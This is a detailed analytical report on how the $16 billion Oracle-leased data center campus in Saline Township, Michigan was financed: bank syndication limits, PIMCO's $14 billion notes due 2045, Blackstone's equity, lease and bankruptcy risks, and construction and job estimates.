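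Some evidence supports their version. Blackstone had been in talks since at least September, so Blue Owl did have a competitor, and Bank of America was already leading an effort to raise about $14 billion of debt. But Oracle's claim that the equity talks were "on schedule" was optimistic. The Financial Times reported that Blackstone had not committed itself, and six weeks later Bloomberg's *Blackstone Weighs Bigger Role for Oracle's Michigan Data Center* (2026) still described the firm as in talks. Both sides may have been right about Blue Owl. It may have asked for terms like those of its earlier deals, and Related Digital may have preferred a partner that asked for less.

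The day after the Financial Times report, the state approved the campus's electricity contracts, and Oracle's Pitcock wrote that construction would "move forward rapidly". The approval removed one obstacle for lenders, but by late January enough of them had balked that Blackstone was considering lending to the project as well as owning part of it.

Blackstone eventually committed $2 billion as an owner, about half of what it had first considered. If the owners had put $4 billion into the $16 billion project, the campus could have lost a quarter of its value before the lenders lost anything, rather than an eighth. But it is not clear that anyone ever offered the lenders that much protection. In December, Bank of America was already aiming to raise $14 billion of debt, so Blackstone's larger figure may have belonged to an earlier plan.

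### How unsold loans block new ones

Developers usually borrow from banks to pay for construction. For a very large loan, a few banks underwrite the debt, promising the whole amount on agreed terms before they know who else will lend. They then syndicate the loan, selling pieces to other banks, insurers and investment funds. The underwriters earn a fee for bearing the risk that nobody wants the pieces at the agreed price.

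A hypothetical bank will risk no more than $6 billion on any one company. It underwrites $5 billion of a loan that depends on Oracle's rent, and plans to keep $1 billion. If it sells the other $4 billion, it can underwrite another $5 billion for the next Oracle site. If it sells nothing, it has room for only $1 billion and has to turn the next developer away, even if it thinks the project is sound.

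By the winter, JPMorgan Chase and the Japanese bank MUFG had led $38 billion of loans for two campuses that Oracle would lease, $23.25 billion for the one in Texas and $14.75 billion for the one in Wisconsin, according to Amodeo in *Record US$38b debt sale nears for Oracle-tied data centres*. Another group had lent $18 billion for the New Mexico site. Wallstreetcn's *Scared of being borrowed! Banks are eager to find a "buyer"* (2026) reported that in early February 2026 the banks were trying to sell parts of all these loans, which totaled $56 billion. One banker said, "If banks want to continue lending, they must offload these risks." To attract insurers and pension funds, which normally avoid buildings still under construction, the banks had obtained investment-grade ratings for the loans, which was rare for such projects.

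Accounts differ on how badly the sales were going. In Business Insider's *Oracle and OpenAI's data center buildout requires billions in debt*, a person familiar with the Texas and Wisconsin loans said that interest had diminished but the syndication had succeeded overall, and that a slowdown was normal near the end of such a large sale. In March, however, the trade magazine Project Finance International still described the $38 billion as in syndication, and its *DC deals go short* (2026) found that anyone trying to resell data center loans faced "a tough crowd".

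Some banks offered the loans at a discount, according to a Financial Times report summarized in The Decoder's *Building AI data centers is becoming a stress test for banks*. Selling at a discount is stronger evidence of trouble than a slow sale, because the bank loses money immediately. Banks also considered significant risk transfers, in which a bank keeps a loan on its books but pays an investor to absorb part of any loss.

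The Wall Street Journal reported in April that lenders had reached their limits on exposure to a single company. Benzinga's *Why Oracle's AI Spending Spree Has Wall Street On Edge* recounts that some lenders avoided any project with Oracle as the tenant, and that the developer Crusoe sought a deal with Microsoft instead. This suggests that the shortage of credit was worse for Oracle's landlords than for data center developers in general. Morgan Stanley analysts estimated that Oracle would need over $100 billion beyond its 2026 fundraising by early 2028, so a bank that reached its limit for Oracle by lending to the Michigan campus could expect more requests for loans.

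### 450 basis points

The clearest public evidence of what lenders were charging was a January 26 note to clients from the investment bank TD Cowen. Banks usually set the interest rate on a construction loan as a spread over SOFR, a benchmark that tracks the cost of overnight loans secured by US government debt. They measure the spread in basis points, or hundredths of a percentage point. The Texas and Wisconsin loans had spreads of 250 basis points. For newer projects with Oracle as the tenant, TD Cowen found spreads of 300 to 450.

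Bisnow describes the 450 basis points as a premium over the standard rates for such projects. Wallstreetcn measures them from SOFR, which is more plausible because it prices the old and new loans against the same benchmark.

SOFR was then about 3.7%, so a loan at the old spread would have cost around 6.2% a year, and one at the top of the new range around 8.2%. On $14 billion, the difference would have been about $280 million a year.

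The higher spreads also made the older loans harder to sell. An investor who can earn 400 basis points on a new loan will not pay full price for one that earns 250. Over four years, the 150-basis-point difference is worth about 5 cents on the dollar, so a bank selling $4 billion of the older debt at that discount would lose $200 million. A banker quoted by Wallstreetcn said buyers were hesitating because something with a higher yield might be on sale two weeks later. Their hesitation left the banks with less room to lend, which helped push spreads up further.

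TD Cowen also said that US banks had pulled back from lending to Oracle-linked projects and that private operators leasing to the company were struggling to find financing, according to Capacity. It described some banks as "still open to lending" and discussed the rates they charged.

### Oracle's credit

Lenders to the campus also looked closely at Oracle's finances. S&P rated the company BBB and Moody's rated it Baa2, equivalent grades that are two steps above junk (speculative debt). Both agencies had given Oracle a negative outlook, a warning of a possible downgrade. The Next Web's *Oracle needed the world's biggest bond fund* reports that analysts at UBS thought a fall to junk was unlikely.

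The main strain was capital spending. In December, Oracle raised its forecast for the year to May 2026 by $15 billion, to about $50 billion, according to the investor Tunguz. The new forecast was more than twice what Oracle had spent the year before, and the final figure was higher.

The price of credit default swaps gives a rough measure of the alarm. In November 2025, insuring $100 of Oracle's debt for five years cost about $1.08 a year. By April 2026 it cost nearly $1.98, a record, according to *What the Bond Market Knows*, from the newsletter Spinel Capital. If Oracle's creditors recovered 40% of their money in a default, the seller of a swap would lose $60, so a fee of $1.98 would cover a default risk of about 3.3% a year, or roughly 15% over five years. This probably overstates what traders expected, because sellers also want a profit for bearing that risk. Banks stuck with Oracle-linked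 loans may also have pushed the price up by buying swaps as a hedge. Bloomberg's *Wall Street Races to Cut Its Risk From AI's Borrowing Binge* (2025) had treated the rise in Oracle's swap prices as a sign that banks were hurrying to shed risk.

On January 14, a group of Oracle bondholders led by the Ohio Carpenters' Pension Plan sued the company and its underwriters over an $18 billion bond sale in September 2025, alleging that the offering had misled investors, according to 9fin.

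Oracle eased the pressure for a while on February 1, when it announced that it would raise up to $50 billion during 2026, about half of it from shares and related securities. The next day it sold $25 billion of bonds. Bloomberg's *Oracle $25 Billion Bond Sale Helps Ease Fears of AI Debt Wave* (2026) reported that the sale attracted record demand, although Oracle's debt had been trading like junk-rated debt for weeks. Analysts at Bank of America said the announcement had helped the wider market by making clear how much Oracle would borrow, according to Fortune (2026). The bank was then trying to find buyers for the Michigan debt, so it had its own interest in a calmer market. Shareholders were less pleased with the plan to sell more stock, which had already lost more than half its value since September, Fortune noted.

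Swap prices rose again to a record within weeks. On April 28, four days after the campus's bonds were priced, they stood at about $1.77, according to Treasury & Risk (2026). But the February sale had shown that bond investors would buy a large amount of Oracle's debt when banks had little room for it. The next month, the developer Applied Digital sold $2.15 billion of bonds, less than a sixth of what the Michigan project needed, for a North Dakota data center that an Oracle subsidiary will lease for 15 years. The bonds had junk ratings and yielded about 7%, PFI reported.

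### Rent for unused capacity

The lenders' main demand on the lease was that Oracle owe rent for the whole campus even if it did not use all the capacity. The lease's original wording is not public, so it is hard to say how much flexibility Oracle gave up. A lease might, for instance, let the tenant take over halls in stages as it needs them, or hand some back.

If the full rent were $1.5 billion a year and Oracle paid only for the 60% of the campus it used, the rent would be $900 million. Interest on the bonds is $1.05 billion, so the project company would be $150 million short before repaying any principal. It could pay its interest only if Oracle used at least 70% of the campus. Under the revised lease, Oracle would owe the full $1.5 billion even if half the data halls were unused.

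The change resembles the minimum bill in the electricity contracts, and Oracle had a similar reason to accept it. Oracle had promised computing capacity to OpenAI and could not deliver it without a building. It now carries more of the risk that OpenAI will need less capacity than expected. In March, PFI reported that Oracle and OpenAI had dropped plans to use an 800-megawatt expansion at Abilene, Texas, after negotiations over financing and changes in OpenAI's needs. Meta was considering taking the space, which suggests that Oracle might also find another user for spare halls in Michigan while computing capacity is scarce.

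It is unclear whether Blackstone settled its investment before or after Oracle agreed to the change. If it was after, Blackstone got a safer lease than the one Blue Owl had turned down.

Even with the new wording, investors in April were still concerned about construction delays and about Oracle leaving the lease, according to AI Directory's summary of a Financial Times report. A tenant does not normally pay for halls that the landlord has failed to finish. The value of a promise to pay for empty space also depends on whether the company that made it can pay.

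### The bargain over maturity

Late in 2025, Dan Ivascyn, PIMCO's chief investment officer, offered a way to raise the money without using up the banks' lending capacity. PIMCO would be the lead investor if the debt was issued as long-term bonds that lasted as long as Oracle's lease and paid a higher yield. A July 2026 Bloomberg article, republished by Advisor Perspectives, describes the negotiation based on accounts from people familiar with it.

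Bank of America and Related Digital wanted shorter debt, which some other investors had shown early interest in buying. They also wanted a call option, the right to repay early. Developers commonly borrow for a few years during construction, when the risk is greatest, and replace the loan with a cheaper one once the tenant is paying rent. The Texas and Wisconsin loans had been due to run for four years, with two possible one-year extensions.

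A call option is worth a lot to the borrower on debt of this size. If the project company were paying 7.5% on $14 billion and could later borrow at 6%, refinancing would save it $210 million a year. The lender would lose the same amount, because it would get its money back when new loans of similar risk paid only 6%. If rates rose instead, the borrower would keep the old debt. An unrestricted call option therefore leaves the lender earning below-market interest if rates rise, with little of the gain if they fall.

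PIMCO objected to short debt because of refinancing risk. A four-year loan signed in April 2026 would fall due in April 2030, or in April 2032 with both extensions. OpenAI's contract with Oracle reportedly ends in 2032, so the project company might have had to refinance $14 billion while lenders were unsure whether OpenAI would renew. It would not have to refinance bonds that last as long as the lease and are gradually repaid from the rent.

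In return, PIMCO gave up a protection that shorter-term lenders have. A bank with a four-year loan can insist on repayment at maturity and refuse to lend again if Oracle looks weaker, while a bondholder with the same doubts in 2030 can only sell the bond at the market price.

Bank of America did not take up the offer at first, but came back months later, after the winter's trouble with the other Oracle loans. By April 7, Bank of America and PIMCO were discussing roughly $14 billion of debt, possibly as a bond, according to Bloomberg's *Pimco Said to Weigh $14 Billion Debt Deal for Oracle Data Center* (2026). The financing had begun as a construction loan and became a bond issue due in 2045. PIMCO accepted a call option, but in a form that protected its returns. Borrowers usually provide that protection by paying a premium to make up for the interest the investor would lose if the bond is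 repaid early.

### Did the banks retreat, or did PIMCO win?

The Next Web wrote that PIMCO became the main lender because US banks had retreated, doubting that demand for AI computing would last. Bloomberg reported that PIMCO used its size to dictate the deal's structure and "got its way".

There is good evidence that banks pulled back from Oracle projects, but The Next Web overstates the case in saying that American banks were unwilling to anchor the deal because they doubted demand. A bank that has reached its limit on exposure to Oracle has to refuse the next loan whatever it thinks of AI. Banks also stayed in the deal. Bank of America ran it from start to finish, and Goldman Sachs, Wells Fargo and Crédit Agricole joined it in buying the bonds from the project company for resale, according to Paul Hastings. The banks were still willing to earn fees on the project but wanted other investors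 to fund it, and reselling bonds is much less risky than holding a construction loan for years, especially when one investor has agreed to buy most of them.

Bloomberg's account fits the sequence of events better. PIMCO made its offer before TD Cowen published its note, and the final bonds look much like what PIMCO had asked for. But the account is flattering to PIMCO, whose chief executive had boasted on television that "we flexed our size". PIMCO had been just as large in late 2025, when Bank of America was still looking at cheaper offers. By April, the alternatives had become scarcer and more expensive. The banks' difficulties probably explain why PIMCO could set the terms then but not in December.

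In an earlier $29 billion financing for a Meta data center in Louisiana, PIMCO had obtained a promise that Meta would compensate investors if it left the lease and the building's value fell below a set level. Bloomberg reported no such promise from Oracle. Some of the investors the banks approached for the rest of the Michigan bonds wanted the call option removed altogether and a yield more than one percentage point above that of Oracle's own bonds due in 2040.

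## April 2026: the terms of the $14 billion bond and the $2 billion of equity

Some investors were still pressing for better terms on Friday, April 24, the day of the sale. That afternoon, Newsquawk's *Investors reportedly pushing for a higher yield on USD 14bln of Oracle* (2026) relayed the Financial Times report of their demands. Bank of America priced the bonds the same day, and at 8:10 p.m. Related Digital announced that it had secured the financing.

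### Who put in what

The seller and the investors agree on the coupon and the price at pricing. The investors pay at closing, when the borrower issues the bonds and interest starts to build up. Related Digital said on April 24 that the closing was still subject to customary conditions. It took place on April 30.

The parties disclosed the size, coupon, maturity and issuer of the notes, and the rating agency KBRA (2026) published its opinion of them. Unnamed people told Bloomberg the price and how the money was divided. The Star ran Bloomberg's article as *Oracle’s US$16bil data centre financing wraps*.

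| Item | Term or amount | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Campus | $16 billion | Related Digital |
| Debt | $14 billion of 7.500% senior secured notes due 2045 | Paul Hastings |
| Issuer | RD Michigan Property Owner I LLC, the project company | Paul Hastings |
| Rating | BBB, stable outlook | KBRA |
| Form of sale | 144A offering | Bloomberg's sources, in The Star |
| Issue price | 98.75 cents on the dollar | Bloomberg's sources, in The Star |
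| PIMCO's purchase | About $10 billion | Bloomberg's sources, in The Star |
| Blackstone's equity | About $2 billion | Bloomberg, in The Star |
| Related Digital's equity | Some, amount undisclosed | Related Digital |

The $14 billion of debt is 87.5% of the $16 billion financing. The notes sold at 98.75 cents on the dollar, so they raised about $13.8 billion. Blackstone's $2 billion brings the total to about $15.8 billion, so either the $16 billion figure is rounded or Related Digital covered the difference with its own money.

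The notes may have raised slightly less than that. *报道：AI融资弄潮儿Pimco见好就收* (Yang Chen, 2026), a Chinese-language summary of an October Bloomberg report, states that PIMCO paid well below the official issue price as the anchor investor, but does not give the price it paid. If PIMCO paid 97, for example, its $10 billion of notes cost $175 million less than at 98.75, and either the project company or the banks gave up that money.

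Some reports, including one in The Next Web, put the financing at $16.3 billion. The Next Web breaks that figure down into roughly $14 billion of bonds and $2 billion of equity, which leaves $300 million unexplained. Related Digital's undisclosed stake could explain the difference, but none of the parties has used the $16.3 billion figure. The article wrongly calls the package the largest technology debt deal ever for a single facility, since Meta's data center in Louisiana had already raised $27.3 billion of debt. It also counts the whole $16.3 billion toward its $72 billion total for the debt of Oracle's data center partners, although at least $2 billion is equity.

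### The repayment schedule

The yearly interest is $1.05 billion, or about $2.9 million a day. According to The Next Web, the notes run for 19.5 years, with six years of interest-only payments followed by 13 years of amortization. Those periods total 19 years, half a year short of the full term. The simplest explanation is that the interest-only period lasts six and a half years, until about October 2032.

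The size of each installment is not public. If the project company makes level annual payments for 13 years, as on an ordinary mortgage, each payment would be about $1.72 billion. The first would cover $1.05 billion of interest and about $670 million of principal. Interest over the 13 years would total about $8.4 billion, and the half year left out of this calculation would add roughly $500 million.

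On the same assumption, the project company would pay down the debt slowly:

| After the payment in | Principal still owed (calculated) |
|---|---|
| 2032 | $14.0 billion |
| 2035 | $11.8 billion |
| 2037 | $10.1 billion |
| 2040 | $7.0 billion |
| 2042 | $4.5 billion |
| 2045 | Nothing |

On this schedule, the project company would still owe the full $14 billion when OpenAI's contract with Oracle reportedly ends in 2032, and its payments to bondholders would soon rise by nearly two-thirds. It would still owe half of the principal in 2040. Because PIMCO insisted on long-term debt, the company does not have to refinance in the early 2030s, but bondholders are exposed to Oracle for a long time.

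KBRA calculated an average debt service coverage ratio of 1.14, which provides some indirect evidence about the rent. The ratio means that the project company should have $1.14 available for every dollar it owes on the notes. With level payments of $1.72 billion a year, the company would have about $1.96 billion a year available, nearly all of it from rent, and the owners would keep about $240 million. The margin could be smaller in some years, since 1.14 is an average.

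A ratio that low is less worrying for a building whose single tenant owes a fixed rent and pays the running costs than for a hotel, whose income changes every night. But the project company can lose only about 12% of its income before it can't cover its debt payments, so the notes depend heavily on the leases and on Oracle's ability to honor them.

### What Oracle guarantees

"Senior secured" means that noteholders are repaid before other creditors and have a claim on specified property, which here includes the campus. KBRA says buildings could be sold or released from the "collateral pool", and warns that this could lead to a downgrade if it left less income to cover the debt.

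The campus has four buildings, each with its own lease. The parties count only three because they leave out the one KBRA calls the core. KBRA puts the capacity at 974 megawatts, slightly below the "more than a gigawatt" in the announcements. The tenant on all four leases is a subsidiary, Oracle America Cloud Services LLC, and Oracle Corporation guarantees the leases. If the subsidiary misses a payment, the project company can demand the rent from Oracle Corporation.

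Nothing published suggests that Oracle guarantees the notes as well as the leases. The difference would matter if something other than unpaid rent caused trouble, such as the project company running out of money halfway through construction. Oracle would then owe only what the leases require, when they require it, whereas a guarantee of the notes would oblige it to make sure that investors received all $14 billion.

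The leases are triple-net, so Oracle pays the property taxes, insurance and maintenance as well as the rent. KBRA found that the landlord has no duty to maintain even the structure of the buildings once construction is complete. It also expected the leases to have no service-level agreements, which would reduce the rent after, say, a cooling failure. Oracle has only limited rights to end a lease or reduce the rent. The exact conditions are not public, and a single exception could be worth billions of dollars to either side.

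Oracle can sublet space, so if OpenAI left, it could bring in another computing company, but it would still owe the full rent. It needs the landlord's consent to transfer a lease to an outside company, but not to an affiliate. *The Data Center Lease is the Bond* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Clifford Chance, which worked on the deal, advises landlords not to release the original guarantor unless the new tenant meets agreed standards. If Oracle's guaranty stays in place, transfers to affiliates should make little difference to bondholders.

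The borrower is the project company, but nearly all of the campus's cash flow is rent that Oracle guarantees. The Next Web's description of the investors as lending against the campus's cash flows rather than Oracle's creditworthiness therefore fits only the legal structure. KBRA lists a decline in the tenant's credit as a possible reason for a downgrade, and Clifford Chance places the notes in a category of data center bonds whose ratings follow the tenant's.

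The rating fits that description, since BBB was also S&P's rating of Oracle at the time. KBRA called the construction risk "elevated" but judged that the protections around it were strong enough to support the rating. That was fairly generous, since agencies have rated some other data center bonds below the tenant because of risks such as late completion, according to Clifford Chance. The firm also says that agencies treat the same lease terms differently, so choosing an agency is part of designing a deal. KBRA's BBB is therefore only a rough guide to what S&P or Moody's would have decided.

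### If Oracle defaults

The owners would stop receiving their share of the rent as soon as the project company's income no longer covered what it owed on the notes. The company would normally use any cash reserves next, and once those ran out, the bondholders would receive less than they were due. PIMCO would have taken about 71% of any such loss if it had kept all the bonds it bought, but it later sold around half.

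If Oracle went bankrupt, the bondholders' losses would depend largely on whether it still wanted the campus. Under US bankruptcy law, a company can usually keep or reject a lease. To keep one, it has to pay the overdue rent and continue paying in full. A reorganized Oracle with paying customers in the Michigan data halls would have a strong reason to do that, since rent is probably a small part of the cost of running them. The campus's bondholders could then lose little or nothing, while holders of Oracle's ordinary bonds took a large loss.

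If Oracle rejected the leases in bankruptcy, the landlord would instead have a weaker claim than Oracle's ordinary bondholders. The law generally limits a landlord's claim for future rent to one year's rent or 15% of the remaining term, whichever is greater, and never more than three years' rent. Ordinary bondholders can claim everything they are owed.

Suppose Oracle went bankrupt and rejected the leases at the end of 2032, with 13 years left and rent of $1.96 billion a year. The project company could claim rent for 15 percent of the remaining term, which is just under two years, or about $3.8 billion. If Oracle's unsecured creditors recovered 40 cents on the dollar, the project company would collect about $1.5 billion, while holders of $14 billion of Oracle's own bonds would collect $5.6 billion.

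The bondholders would also have the campus, from which they would need to get about $12.5 billion to be repaid in full. They could sell it or use a new tenant's rent to pay off the debt over time. A tenant paying 60% of Oracle's rent would bring in about $1.2 billion a year, enough to cover the interest but not the scheduled principal, so the bondholders might agree to extend the notes rather than sell the campus at a low price.

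Oracle would be most likely to fail during a surplus of computing capacity, when a gigawatt of empty data halls would also be hardest to rent. The bondholders would be much safer if Oracle failed because of debts elsewhere while demand for computing stayed strong.

### If the buildings are late

A construction delay can hurt a lender because it raises building costs and because interest keeps falling due before any rent arrives. Over six months without rent, the project company would owe about $525 million in interest.

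The leases transfer much of the second risk to Oracle. Each has what KBRA calls a "date certain rent commencement", so the rent starts on a fixed date instead of when the builder delivers the building. Oracle also cannot cancel a lease because a building is late. This is unusually favorable to the landlord, although limited reductions in rent might still apply to unfinished space.

KBRA expected the builder to substantially complete the four buildings at intervals between December 2026 and January 2028, and described a "substantial schedule cushion" between the construction timetable and the leases. A short delay might therefore not affect the rent. After a longer one, Oracle could be paying rent on halls it could not use, while OpenAI waited for the computing Oracle had promised.

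Extra construction costs would fall on others. The budget includes a contingency of about 12.4% for unexpected costs. If the budget is the full $16 billion, that is roughly $2 billion, as much as Blackstone invested. The general contractor, Walbridge Aldinger, has agreed to a guaranteed maximum price, under which a builder normally pays for overruns on the agreed work but not for changes the developer orders.

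The builder, Walbridge, might also fail. KBRA estimated that replacing it would add 7% to 13% to the guaranteed price. Because that price is only part of the budget, the contingency would probably cover even a 13% increase, but little of the contingency would be left for other problems.

Related Companies, the developer's parent, has also given a limited guaranty during construction, though the limit is undisclosed. Creditors of a failed project usually have no claim on the parent's other assets. The guaranty is an exception, and it gives Related a reason to finish the campus even if its own investment is small.

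Losses from an overrun would probably fall first on the contingency, then on the contractor up to the limits of its contract, on Related under its guaranty, on the owners' investment and finally on the notes. Investors would have to worry about losses exhausting all of these only if the project went badly wrong early, when the project company would already owe $14 billion and the half-built data halls would be worth far less than finished ones.

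Some of this risk disappeared during the week of the sale. In its preliminary rating on April 24, KBRA noted that the final orders for fitting out the buildings were still pending. The developer had placed them by May 1.

### If the campus is worth little in 2045

KBRA found that repaying the notes does not rely on Oracle renewing its leases. The original leases last long enough to pay off the debt, so repayment should not depend on what the campus is worth when they end. If Oracle pays for the whole term and then leaves, the bondholders will have received everything they were promised, even if the data halls are obsolete. The owners will be left with the land and buildings, and may have to pay to remove the buildings, because the consent judgment requires the developer to restore the site if it stands unused for five years.

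If rent starts around October 2027 and total income is 1.14 times total payments on the notes, the owners would earn about $3.9 billion over 18 years after those payments, before taxes and other expenses. That is almost twice a $2 billion investment. If the money came in evenly, their return would be about 7% a year, less than the bondholders get for taking much less risk.

Blackstone presumably expects to do better. The surplus might come early, while the project company pays only interest, which would raise the annual return considerably. The owners could also sell the campus before the notes mature, or find a new tenant afterward. Once the debt is repaid, they would keep all of the rent, even if it was modest. Related Digital can also earn development fees, so it might do reasonably well even if the campus turned out to be a mediocre investment.

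The terms of the leases allow them to end early for some reasons, such as the destruction of a building. If that happened, the owners would lose money before the bondholders, as in an Oracle default, but insurance might cover part of the damage.

### Why the notes yield more than Oracle's own bonds

At 98.75 cents on the dollar, the notes yielded about 7.65% at issue, based on the repayment schedule used above. If PIMCO paid 97 cents, its yield was closer to 7.9%.

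In early April, Oracle's bonds due in 2045 were trading at 70.2 cents on the dollar and yielding 6.98%, according to BondbloX. Their price was so low because their coupon is only 4.125%. The new notes' yield differed from theirs by about two-thirds of a percentage point, or $94 million a year on $14 billion. The 2045 bonds' yield is a better comparison than the 6.55% coupon on the bonds Oracle sold in February, because Oracle's borrowing costs had risen since then.

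The investors who wanted a yield one percentage point above that of Oracle's 2040 bonds did not get it. If those bonds also yielded about 7%, the investors were asking for about 8%.

The extra yield compensates investors for several disadvantages compared with Oracle's own bonds. Oracle's bonds are easier to sell and do not depend on a contractor finishing four buildings, and their holders would have a much larger claim in bankruptcy if Oracle rejected the leases. The investors the Financial Times interviewed were uneasy that Oracle is a tenant and not a co-owner of the campus, according to AI Directory's summary of the report.

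The gap slightly understates this compensation. Oracle repays all the principal on its own bonds in 2045, while the project company repays the notes in installments, so the average dollar comes back after about 14 years. Investors usually accept a lower yield when they are repaid sooner, if the risk is the same.

If Oracle went bankrupt and rejected the leases, its own bonds would also lose money, perhaps more than the notes. Most of the notes' additional two-thirds of a point of yield therefore has to compensate investors for construction risk, for the difficulty of selling the notes and for the possibility that the campus is worth less than they hope. Compared with a completely safe bond that yielded 6.98%, the additional yield would compensate for about a 2% chance each year that Oracle rejects the leases, or roughly one in five over a decade, if an investor expected to lose 30% of the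 principal in that event.

The project company's right to repay early is another reason for investors to demand a higher yield. The formula that protects PIMCO against early repayment is not public. Many long-term bonds have a make-whole provision, which requires a borrower that repays early to pay the present value of the remaining interest and principal. The discount rate is usually a government bond yield plus a small margin, which makes early repayment expensive.

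For example, if in 2029 the project company could borrow at 6% and the make-whole formula used a 5% discount rate, refinancing would save it about $1.6 billion in today's money over the rest of the schedule. The make-whole premium would be about $2.8 billion, so the company would be better off keeping the old notes. Such a clause lets the owners repay the debt if they need to, perhaps to sell the campus, without letting them deprive PIMCO of its 7.5% whenever rates fall. If the clause instead allowed repayment at par after a few years, PIMCO would have given up much more.

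### The Louisiana comparison

PIMCO had already led the debt financing for Meta's Hyperion campus in Louisiana, a deal that closed in October 2025. Blue Owl, an outside investor, owns 80% of the Hyperion venture and Meta owns 20%, according to The Information. The borrower, Beignet Investor LLC, raised $27.3 billion of debt for a campus of about two gigawatts, according to S&P Global Ratings' *Understanding Our 'A+' Rating For Meta & Blue Owl Data Center Megaproject*.

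Meta's leases are much shorter than Oracle's. Meta announced that they have an initial term of four years with options to extend, so the company could leave long before investors had their money back. The residual value guarantee that PIMCO had obtained makes up for this. It is a promise to compensate investors, up to a cap, and covers the first 16 years of operations.

As a hypothetical example, suppose the guaranteed value were $20 billion, the cap $12 billion and the campus worth $11 billion when Meta left. Meta would pay $9 billion. If the campus were worth only $5 billion, Meta would pay $12 billion and the venture would be $3 billion short. This is why a guarantee of this kind covers most plausible losses but not all possible ones.

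Bloomberg's *Meta's Backstop Is Linchpin for $26 Billion AI Data-Center Deal* (2025) credited Meta's guarantee with setting off a bidding war among lenders. According to the trade publication IFR, S&P decided that it did not need to treat the venture's debt as Meta's own because the short leases gave Meta enough freedom. S&P assigned no value to the guarantee in that calculation.

Oracle's leases, by contrast, last until the notes are repaid, so there is no planned date on which Oracle can leave and investors would have to sell the building. A residual value guarantee would add little while those leases remain in force, but it could help if Oracle used one of its limited rights to terminate them.

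The Michigan and Louisiana deals are more alike in their construction terms. *Study*, a blog post by findvalue23 that draws on an S&P summary of the Louisiana deal, reports that Meta must pay full rent even if the campus is late, in exchange for credits that it receives gradually. Meta also covers construction costs above 105% of the budget. In Michigan, the fixed rent date offers similar protection against delay, but the known backing for overruns comes from Walbridge and Related, which have far less money than Meta.

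The tenants' own finances make the largest difference. S&P rated the Louisiana debt A+, one step below Meta and four steps above the BBB that a different agency gave the Michigan notes. A residual value guarantee and a lease guaranty are both promises by the tenant to pay. Oracle's longer leases give bondholders a stronger contract, but Meta is much more likely than Oracle to be able to keep a promise of that size.

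## 2026: construction, jobs, water and the neighbors

The project company has owed interest on its bonds since April 30, 2026, but it collects no rent until the dates fixed in Oracle's leases. Investors therefore need the buildings to go up roughly on schedule. The companies report steady progress but have published few dates that outsiders could check it against.

### When the work began

Related Digital started preparing the site before it had all its permits. On September 24, 2025, twelve days after suing the township, it asked the Michigan Department of Environment, Great Lakes, and Energy (EGLE) for a waiver to begin installing backup generators before it had a permit, at its own risk. According to Planet Detroit (2026), EGLE granted the waiver on October 17, two days after the parties filed the consent judgment. Natalie Ravitz, the developer's spokesperson, said the company never needed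 the waiver because it received its air permit on January 13. Michigan Enjoyer, an opinionated news site, reports that some early grading also went ahead under a "do it at your own risk" warning.

Construction proper began in the first quarter of 2026, according to ENR's *Oracle's $16B Michigan Data Center Secures Financing as Power Contracts Face Appeals*, and The American Bazaar reported that it began in February. At about that time, the township's consulting engineer told the board that Related Digital was working on concrete foundations, The Sun Times News (2026) reported. By the ceremonial groundbreaking on June 1, more than 700 workers were on the site and every building was under construction.

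### Progress and handover dates

Union workers had worked more than 200,000 hours by May, according to Construction Owners' *Walbridge Leads Construction on $16B Michigan AI Data Center Campus*. The total passed 300,000 by June 1 and reached one million by September 28.

Oracle and its partners were optimistic on June 1 when they described the first of the three data center buildings as "nearing completion". By November, Oracle's *AI Data Centers* described Compute 01, presumably the same building, only as fully enclosed. Workers had finished all 18 transmission towers but were still installing and testing the main electrical systems.

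The companies have not announced a handover date for each building. The public dates come from several sources and refer to different things. The latest is in *Are you interested in long-term work on The Barn Data Center Project?* (2026), a recruiting flyer from the United Association, the plumbers' and pipefitters' union.

| Milestone | Expected date | Source |
|---|---|---|
| First building substantially complete | December 2026 | KBRA |
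| Campus starts drawing power | January 2027 | DTE |
| Campus reaches full demand | December 2027 | DTE |
| Construction complete | Fourth quarter of 2027 | ENR |
| Last building substantially complete | January 2028 | KBRA |
| Operations start | Early 2028 | Bridge Michigan |
| Construction continues until at least | April 2028 | United Association |

Most of these dates are compatible. Bridge Michigan's date for operations probably refers to the whole campus, since Oracle could start using the first building much earlier. The union's date may include work Oracle needs after it takes over the halls, or it may allow for delays.

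The first building has the least time to spare. If it was still in electrical testing in November, it would be hard to finish in December. Because the rent starts on fixed dates, a delay of a month or two should not cost bondholders anything.

### The construction jobs

The companies expect the project to create more than 2,500 union construction jobs. Oracle's *Saline Township, Michigan Data Center* (2026) gives a range of 2,500 to 3,000. Neither figure shows how long a job lasts or how many people will be on the site at once.

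The reported hours give a better estimate of the workforce. Workers logged about 700,000 hours between June 1 and September 28, or roughly 41,000 a week. That equals about 700 people on average if everyone worked the six ten-hour days a week advertised in the pipefitters' flyer, or about 1,000 at 40 hours a week. The 2,500 figure may therefore count everyone who works there at some point, unless the companies expect a much larger workforce in 2027. The pipefitters' union alone expects to need 600 to 700 members at the peak.

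Experienced pipefitters on the project earn $53.15 an hour, or $80.18 with benefits, plus $6 an hour for shift work. If overtime pays time and a half, a 60-hour week brings in about $3,700 before tax. Oracle says it will prioritize local residents and contractors. The union advertised the work on its national website, in English and Spanish, which suggests it expected some members to come from elsewhere.

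A project labor agreement covers 14 unions. Such agreements normally set pay and working conditions for a whole project and ban strikes, so they give unions a strong reason to support the project and builders some protection against delay. They do not usually require contractors to employ a set number of people.

### The permanent jobs

The companies also forecast more than 450 jobs on the site and 1,500 elsewhere in Washtenaw County. The on-site figure is the clearest of the estimates because it covers the people who will run and guard the campus after it opens.

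Oracle calls the 1,500 jobs "support roles" and does not say who would employ them. DBTA's *Oracle is on Track to Power New Data Center in Michigan* lists technicians, electrical engineers, supply-chain staff and security specialists, but the list covers both estimates together. OpenAI's *Building the infrastructure for the Intelligence Age in Michigan* (2026) adds 1,000 "indirect jobs". Economists normally use that term for jobs at suppliers, so it is unclear what other work the 1,500 would do.

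All these numbers seem to come from the companies, which have not published how they calculated them. Governor Gretchen Whitmer's office repeated the main ones in an October 2025 release, which The Saline Post reprinted as *Gov. Whitmer Announces Open AI, Oracle Behind Saline Township Data Center*. Bridge Michigan later attributed the 450 figure to state officials. That attribution can make the estimate look better supported than it is, because the state does not appear to have made its own.

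The reported terms of the consent judgment include no job requirement. Oracle labels the job figures on its page as forward-looking statements, meaning investors should not treat them as promises. The page listed information about openings as "coming soon". The companies have not reported how many permanent staff they have hired.

Bridge Michigan puts the full investment at $56 billion, made up of $16 billion for the campus and $40 billion for Oracle to equip it. Divided by the job estimates, that gives:

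| Investment | Per on-site job (450) | Per on-site or county job (1,950) |
|---|---|---|
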